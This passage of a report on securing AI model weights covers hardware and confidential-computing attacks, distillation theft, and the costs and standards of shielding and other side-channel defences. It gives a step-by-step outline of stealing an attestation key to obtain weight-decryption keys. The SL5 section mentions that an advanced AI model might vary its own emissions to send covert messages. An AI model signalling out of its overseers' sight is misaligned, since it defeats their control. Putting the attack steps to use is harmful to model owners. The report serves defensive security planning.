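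Some attacks on confidential computing need no hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A cloud operator could alter the firmware that starts the server so that SEV-SNP reported that it was working when part of it had never been set up. The operator could then read customers' memory, and the attack worked every time. AMD released firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved a similar result by another path through the same part of the chip. Updates can fix flaws like these, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* notes that no simple software patch can stop DDRop.

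### What chip makers leave out

Intel and AMD do not claim to stop these physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel said of WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice issued with AMD's in October. Nvidia also relied on physical security after BarraCUDA, advising that attackers be kept away from the hardware.

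Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. But many customers buy it because they don't want to trust the operator, who has the most physical access. Chuang and colleagues point out that some services even let anyone with a suitable processor join, wherever it is.

Intel tells customers to find out how well a platform's owner protects it physically. It also recommends a stronger encryption mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. A year later, DDRop showed that this mode protected other customers' data, but that attackers could still forge the report for a machine of their own.

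Side channels also fall outside what chip makers promise to protect against. *TDXRay* (2026), which traces how protected programs use memory, observes that most deployments of confidential computing exclude side channels inside the processor and leave application developers to deal with them. AMD responded to *TDXRay* that the techniques were known and out of scope. These exclusions determine who is responsible for an attack, but have no bearing on how likely it is. Chip makers leave interposers to the operator as well, so an operator that ignores side channels because interposers are easier for an attacker still has to deal with interposers.

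### Why keys are such good targets

A 256-bit key is about 60 billion times smaller than a trillion 16-bit weights, so a side channel far too slow to leak the weights can still leak the key that decrypts them.

A thief who has extracted a key also needs the encrypted file, which may be on a storage server, in a backup or on a drive that a technician can remove. The key must also be the one that opens that file. Many systems encrypt each file with its own key, then encrypt that key with a master key kept in separate hardware. A sensor near a GPU server might never be close to a machine that handles the master key. If the thief has already copied the file, changing the key doesn't help the owner, because the old key still opens that copy.

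An attestation key works less directly:

1. The thief takes the attestation key from one processor.
2. The thief's own machine uses it to sign a report that claims to be a protected server.
3. The owner's system accepts the report and sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The thief decrypts a copy of the file.

The third step fails if the owner accepts reports only from particular processors in places it trusts. According to Chuang and colleagues, several services have been moving to such checks since TEE.fail. The checks offer less protection against an operator who controls an approved processor and can fit an interposer to it.

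A slow, noisy signal may be enough to steal a key, which makes side channels more competitive with file copying. Targeting keys helps interposers just as much, and they have already extracted keys from server processors with confidential computing switched on, so an attacker who can open the server would still use one. Without that access, an attacker might try an antenna, as in the key-stealing experiment RAND cites, though it is unknown whether that would work on a server in a full rack.

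### What thieves have actually done

The largest campaigns that American companies and agencies alleged in 2026 did not require anyone to be near the machines. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* names the three laboratories in Anthropic's distillation complaint as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February. It said Chinese companies had evaded its restrictions through intermediaries and unauthorised resellers, and that their methods had become more elaborate than collecting a model's written reasoning.

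In a joint warning in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) adds that the agencies alleged the Chinese government may have known. If it did, it was tolerating a cheap remote method, but it could also have been using others.

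Distillation may also be getting cheaper, because a rival who can learn from a model's reasoning (the working it produces before an answer) as well as its answers may need to ask fewer questions. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

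Other thieves want to use a model without paying for it. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes underground markets that sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Criminals and state-linked groups have also broken into companies' cloud servers to run their own models there. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said one case involved a Chinese espionage group.

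These thieves took answers, accounts and computing time, and none of the reports describes them taking weights. But someone who can break into a server to run a model could also copy a model already stored there. As more companies keep customised models on their own servers, those models will become targets too.

The cases are good evidence that rivals and criminals use remote routes when an imitation or a stolen login meets their needs, but poor evidence about anyone who needs the exact weights. Most come from the accusers, who have commercial or political reasons to make the accusations. The cases also overrepresent routes that leave records, such as suspicious accounts in a company's logs, so they can't show how often insiders copy files.

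### If the easier routes close

If an owner encrypts its files, its memory and the connections to its GPUs, and watches its staff closely, a thief who would have copied the files must find another method. This makes a passive sensor relatively more attractive, though the effect is easy to exaggerate.

In another made-up example, an owner has a 3% yearly chance of losing a model through files, insiders or tampering, and a 0.01% chance of losing it through a side channel. Side channels are then about 0.3% of the total risk. If better security cuts the other risks by 99%, to 0.03%, side channels become a quarter of the remaining risk. The chance of losing the model through a side channel stays at 0.01%, unless thieves who gave up on the other routes switch to this one and succeed.

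If other routes closed and thieves switched to side channels, they would be more likely to get a key or an architecture than a whole model. Owners would then have more reason to worry about leaking small secrets, but only a little more reason to worry about losing a whole model this way.

Most of the industry has not reached that point. Cloud companies have sold confidential computing for AI since about 2024, but *CloakLM* puts the added delay at 10–20% and concludes that most models still run without it. Those models' weights cross the connection to the GPU unencrypted, as they did in the Hermes attack. Even where operators use confidential computing, someone who controls the server can still get round it, as the year's software flaws and a $159 circuit board have shown. Thiergart informally estimated that most of the leading laboratories had not finished protecting themselves against criminal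 gangs and insiders.

Individual sites may reach that point much sooner. A developer that owns its building, encrypts its weights and lets only a few people near the servers has already made most of the routes in the first table difficult. It would have more reason to test what an antenna can pick up at its outer wall than a company that rents GPUs by the hour, because the renter's weights are exposed to the operator in simpler ways.

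## What defences cost and what standards ask for

An operator that finds a readable signal at its outer wall can weaken the signal, bury it in noise, or change the computation so that the signal reveals less. Most of these defences assume that the attacker is outside, and they do little against a probe already beside the chip:

| Defence | What it does to the signal | Effect on a probe beside the chip | Main cost |
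|---|---|---|---|
| Metal shielding | Weakens radio waves on their way out | None | Building work, and upkeep of doors and seals |
| Power filters | Smooth out changes in current before they leave the enclosure | None | Equipment |
| Distance | Lets the signal fade before anyone can record it | None | Land and guards |
| Jamming | Covers the signal with radio noise | Little, because the chip is so much closer | Transmitters, and a shield to contain the noise |
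| Dummy workloads | Mix the signal with others from pointless work | Some, if the dummy work runs on the same chip | Computing time |
| Shuffling | Moves each weight's signal to an unpredictable moment | The attacker needs more recordings | Slower computing |
| Masking | Makes the signal depend on random numbers | Strong protection for weights, if done well | At least twice as many multiplications |

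### Metal shielding

A closed metal box, known as a Faraday cage, weakens radio waves that pass through it. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* puts the reduction at tens of decibels. Every 20 decibels (dB) divides the amplitude of the waves by ten, so 60 dB divides the amplitude by 1,000 and the power by a million.

ModelSpy could read a network's architecture from six metres. In an idealised far field, a 60 dB shield would cut that range by a factor of 1,000, to 6 mm from the card. The far-field rule breaks down at distances much greater than 6 mm, so this is not a real range. But the shield would be more than 6 mm from the card, so ModelSpy's equipment should not work outside it.

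A better-equipped attacker could use a larger antenna and average many recordings. Averaging a million recordings reduces random noise enough to make up for 60 dB. At ModelSpy's 0.12 seconds each, an attacker six metres away would need at least this long:

| Shield | ModelSpy's 20 cm antenna | A two-metre antenna |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 33 hours | 20 minutes |
| 100 dB | 38 years | 139 days |

These times assume conditions very favourable to the attacker, since the victim would have to run the same network over and over, and the attacker would have to align recordings in which the signal is far too faint to see. Still, they suggest why someone worried about state attackers might want 100 dB of attenuation, even though 60 dB would stop an attacker whose equipment fits in a backpack.

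A shield doesn't weaken the signal for a probe inside it, and may even help by keeping out interference. But it stops a hidden device from sending its recordings out by radio, so the thief would have to come back for the device or connect it to a cable that leaves the enclosure.

### Doors, cables and pipes

Shielded rooms need openings, and the worst opening largely determines how well the room shields. If the walls provide 100 dB but the door seal provides only 40 dB, the whole room provides about 40 dB. Door seals are a common weak point because their metal strips have to touch the frame all the way round, and the strips wear out or get dirty.

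An operator worried only about published antenna attacks could accept a fairly poorly shielded room. In the same idealised model, 40 dB of shielding would cut ModelSpy's range from 6 metres to 6 cm.

A metal wire that passes through the shield can pick up a signal inside and radiate it outside. Builders can carry data on optical fibre instead, but power still needs metal wire, so each power cable needs a filter where it crosses the shield.

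Air can pass through narrow metal tubes, called waveguides, which block radio waves that are too long to fit. A tube 1 cm wide and 4 cm long weakens radio waves at frequencies up to 10 GHz by about 100 dB, and a panel of many such tubes makes a vent. Cooling water is harder because radio waves are up to about nine times shorter in water than in air, so they can travel along a much narrower pipe. Water also absorbs some of their energy, so a builder would have to measure how much gets out.

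### Filters and distance

A power filter stores energy when the chips use less and releases it when they use more, so the current drawn from the supply varies less than the current the chips use. Slower changes are harder to smooth because the filter has to store more energy. Covering a 50-kilowatt rise in demand takes 25 joules if the rise lasts half a millisecond and 25,000 joules if it lasts half a second. Ordinary filters therefore leave the slowest changes visible, although these are also the least useful for working out a network's layers.

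Distance protects against eavesdropping without any equipment. Each doubling of the distance weakens a far-field signal by 6 dB, so a fence 60 metres away gives 20 dB more protection than a wall at six metres. To match a 60 dB shield, the fence would have to be 6 km away. Distance is a poor substitute for a shield, but a large site may already have enough of it to defeat simple receiving equipment, and unlike a door seal, it doesn't wear out. Distance protects the site only if the operator controls everyone inside the fence.

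### Jamming and dummy workloads

A jammer transmits radio noise that covers the chip's signal. Increasing the noise amplitude tenfold protects against an outside antenna as well as another 20 dB of shielding would, and means the attacker needs about 100 times as many recordings. The operator normally has to put the jammer inside a shield to avoid interfering with other people's radios. MIRI, which proposes combining shields and jammers for treaty inspections, warns that someone must also check both for tampering.

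Dummy workloads are calculations that a chip runs only to confuse an eavesdropper. Fake layers could mislead an attacker who is trying to list the real ones. Dummy work is less effective at hiding weights, because it can change between recordings while the weights stay the same, so averaging the recordings gradually removes it. Dummy work on other chips provides almost no protection against a probe, which picks up the chip it is measuring far more strongly than the neighbouring ones.

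Dummy work uses expensive computing time. If it took up 10% of eight racks costing $4 million each, it would tie up $3.2 million of hardware. MIRI estimates that the parts to enclose and jam the same eight racks would cost at most $150,000.

### Shuffling and masking

An attacker using correlation power analysis needs to know when the chip handles a particular weight. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications on every run. If a weight's multiplication could happen at any of 100 moments, its correlation with the signal at any one moment falls by a factor of 100, and the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many recordings. An attacker who adds up the signal from all 100 moments needs only about 100 times as many. GPUs are fastest when they read weights from memory in long, regular blocks, so thorough shuffling would probably slow them down.

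Masking splits each weight into random parts that add up to it. To hide a weight of 5, the chip could pick the random number 12 and store −7 and 12. For an input of 9, it calculates 9 × −7 = −63 and 9 × 12 = 108, then adds the results to get the correct answer, 45. It picks a new random number for each run. If the random numbers come from a wide enough range, neither part reveals the weight on its own. The attacker has to combine measurements of both, which takes many more recordings when the signal is noisy.

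The method can't be applied directly to activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Applying ReLU separately to the two parts, −63 and 108, gives 0 + 108 = 108 instead of 45, so the chip needs a slower procedure for this step. Large random numbers also use up some of the limited precision of AI chips, which may make the answers less accurate.

Masking at least doubles the multiplications, so for an operator whose accelerators are already fully busy, protecting a whole model could cost about as much as buying the accelerators again. Masking makes more sense for protecting encryption keys, because encryption needs far less computing and its keys are easier to steal through a side channel. Neither masking nor shuffling reliably hides a network's architecture, because the layers still run one after another and larger layers take longer.

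### What shielding costs

Few public cost figures exist for any of these defences in a data centre. In an untested estimate, MIRI puts the cost of the parts to protect $1 billion worth of racks at roughly $1 million to $5 million. It concludes that the price of parts is not an obstacle.

Shutting down a working hall for a week to install shields could cost an operator as much as the parts. If the racks are useful for four years, leaving $1 billion worth of them idle for a week wastes about $4.8 million, which matches MIRI's highest estimate for the parts. In a new building, workers can install the shields before the racks arrive, but a week's delay in opening would cost the same.

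Companies that handle classified information have more experience with shielded rooms. In the United States, these rooms often have to follow ICD 705, a set of rules covering walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and emissions. The Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026) says that compliance has a significant cost, and that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their secure areas were critical. It doesn't give a price that an AI company could use, and the price of an ordinary secure office might not help much, since a hall of accelerators needs far more power and cooling.

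Shielding costs more to fix after construction. Adamo's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle*, a guide from a contractor that works on secure rooms, warns that if a finished room fails its tests, builders may have to remove drywall, add layers of metal foil and fit waveguides. The contractor has an interest in selling early advice, but its warning is plausible.

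### Ordinary security standards

Most commercial data centres don't have to adopt any of these defences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (25 February 2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models for a single owner. It found that current standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" (controls on unintended emissions) except for classified work.

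The foundation suggests building on existing standards, but its main short-term recommendations concern stored copies of models, management networks and incident response. None involves shielding. The foundation treats emissions as a gap, but evidently not the most urgent one.

APC Technology's *Electromagnetic security* reaches a similar conclusion about other standards. The international standard ISO 27001 leaves the decision to each operator's risk assessment, and the EU's NIS2 directive doesn't specifically mention radio shielding. APC sells shielding, so it has a reason to point out the gap, but its account agrees with the foundation's.

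Even the US military doesn't require protection at every site. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), bases the decision on location and how secret the information is. It applies TEMPEST considerations to all sites outside the continental United States but only to selected sites inside it. This supports the sceptics' view that a well-guarded American data centre may not need a shield, though a military base may also have more empty land around it than a data centre does.

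### The NIST draft

The most relevant government document for ordinary AI data centres is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for US agencies and industry. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines threats to the machines and software in an AI data centre. NIST published the draft on 27 July and took comments until 25 September.

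Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels three times, twice in relation to customers who share hardware and once in relation to passwords or similar credentials leaking from management controllers. They don't mention radio emissions, TEMPEST or shielding. They use "model extraction" to mean copying a model by asking it questions.

The omission doesn't mean that NIST considers emissions harmless, because Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its perimeter, and its power and cooling systems to a separate project. But an operator that relied on this draft alone would plan for a spy program on a shared server and not for an antenna next door. It might also trust confidential computing too much, because the draft presents it as protection against the data centre's operator without discussing the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

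The agenda for a NIST workshop on AI data-centre security also included stricter proposals, namely a RAND standard for level 3 and a new standard for level 5 (NIST, 2026).

### The Security Level 5 draft

The level 5 standard comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, for which Thiergart gave the talk on laboratory security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March as a preliminary draft. They consulted security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse the result. It is a voluntary proposal for companies whose models the most capable states might target.

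The draft asks for far more protection against emissions than ordinary standards do:

- **Rooms.** Any system with network access to the protected models must be in a room built to selected parts of ICD 705. The room needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and openings for power, cooling and fire systems must not weaken its walls.
- **Racks.** Machines that handle the most sensitive models also need shielded racks, which provide 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. This gives a second barrier if the room leaks.
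- **People.** At least two authorised people must be present in the protected area at all times, and they must escort visitors. This addresses the probe inside the shield, which metal cannot.
- **Chips.** Accelerators must resist or detect tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data.

Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for shielding the racks. States can extract information from emissions, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its own emissions to send messages. An attacker needs much less in the second case, because a deliberate signal is easier to read than an accidental one.

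The draft's open questions include whether the racks need the full 100 dB of shielding, and whether the protected machines need a separate rack, room or building. The answers could change the price considerably, and the draft contains no cost estimates. It also doesn't include masking or shuffling. However, it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and a later version could add defences that need only new software.

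### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes a narrower solution, with data centres that run finished models but do not train them. This allows simpler machines and stricter rules. The design separates the system into isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components.

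RAND argues that builders could start now with proven technology. Its design requires limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency services and trials. The fixed software and restricted access would make it harder to introduce a spy program or plant a probe. But a data diode controls only the traffic on its own cable, so it can't stop a radio signal from reaching an antenna outside.

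### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They argue that capabilities such as secure buildings "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo similarly argues for having level 5 available in case it becomes strategically important. On this view, operators may be too late if they wait to build shielding until someone has extracted a model from a working data hall through a side channel.

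American intelligence agencies also treated old and new buildings differently when they adopted ICD 705 in 2010. The accompanying standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *ICS 705-1*, required facilities under construction or renovation to comply or request a waiver, but let facilities that already had approval continue under their earlier rules. If agencies that guard state secrets made this allowance, a commercial operator can reasonably do the same.

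But the difference is smaller for racks than for walls. MIRI designed its enclosures for existing data centres. Operators could also install shielded racks when they replace their accelerators, without an extra shutdown.

An operator can also prepare for a shield without buying it. In the earlier example, shielding cost $10 million in a new building and $50 million later. Suppose that spending $1 million on stronger floors, fibre connections and extra space would cut the later cost to $15 million. Ignoring any thefts before the shield is built, preparing is the cheapest choice on average if the chance of needing the shield is between about 3% and 60%. It is cheaper to do nothing below that range and to build the shield at once above it. The operator therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to justify preparing.

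But this reasoning could justify almost any precaution. Someone can always describe a possible attack, point to the enormous value of a leading model, and argue that protection is cheap if it is built in now. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. If an operator spent 0.5% of its hardware budget on each, it would spend 19% in total, and some of that money would go to threats that never materialise.

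Advocates can answer part of this objection. Early spending makes sense only for defences that are hard to add later, so most jammers, dummy workloads and software changes can wait. Researchers have also used antennas to recover real model architectures from desktop computers, so the threat is more than a guess. And a metal room has other uses, such as blocking a hidden transmitter, so protection against side channels doesn't have to justify its whole cost.

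Cheap preparation is easier to justify than a full shield, because nobody has publicly shown that the attack works on a full data hall. An operator could decide in advance what evidence would lead it to finish the shield, such as a readable signal at the fence during tests with a known model. If repeated tests with good equipment found no such signal, the operator could stop after the preparation and spend the remaining money on other risks.
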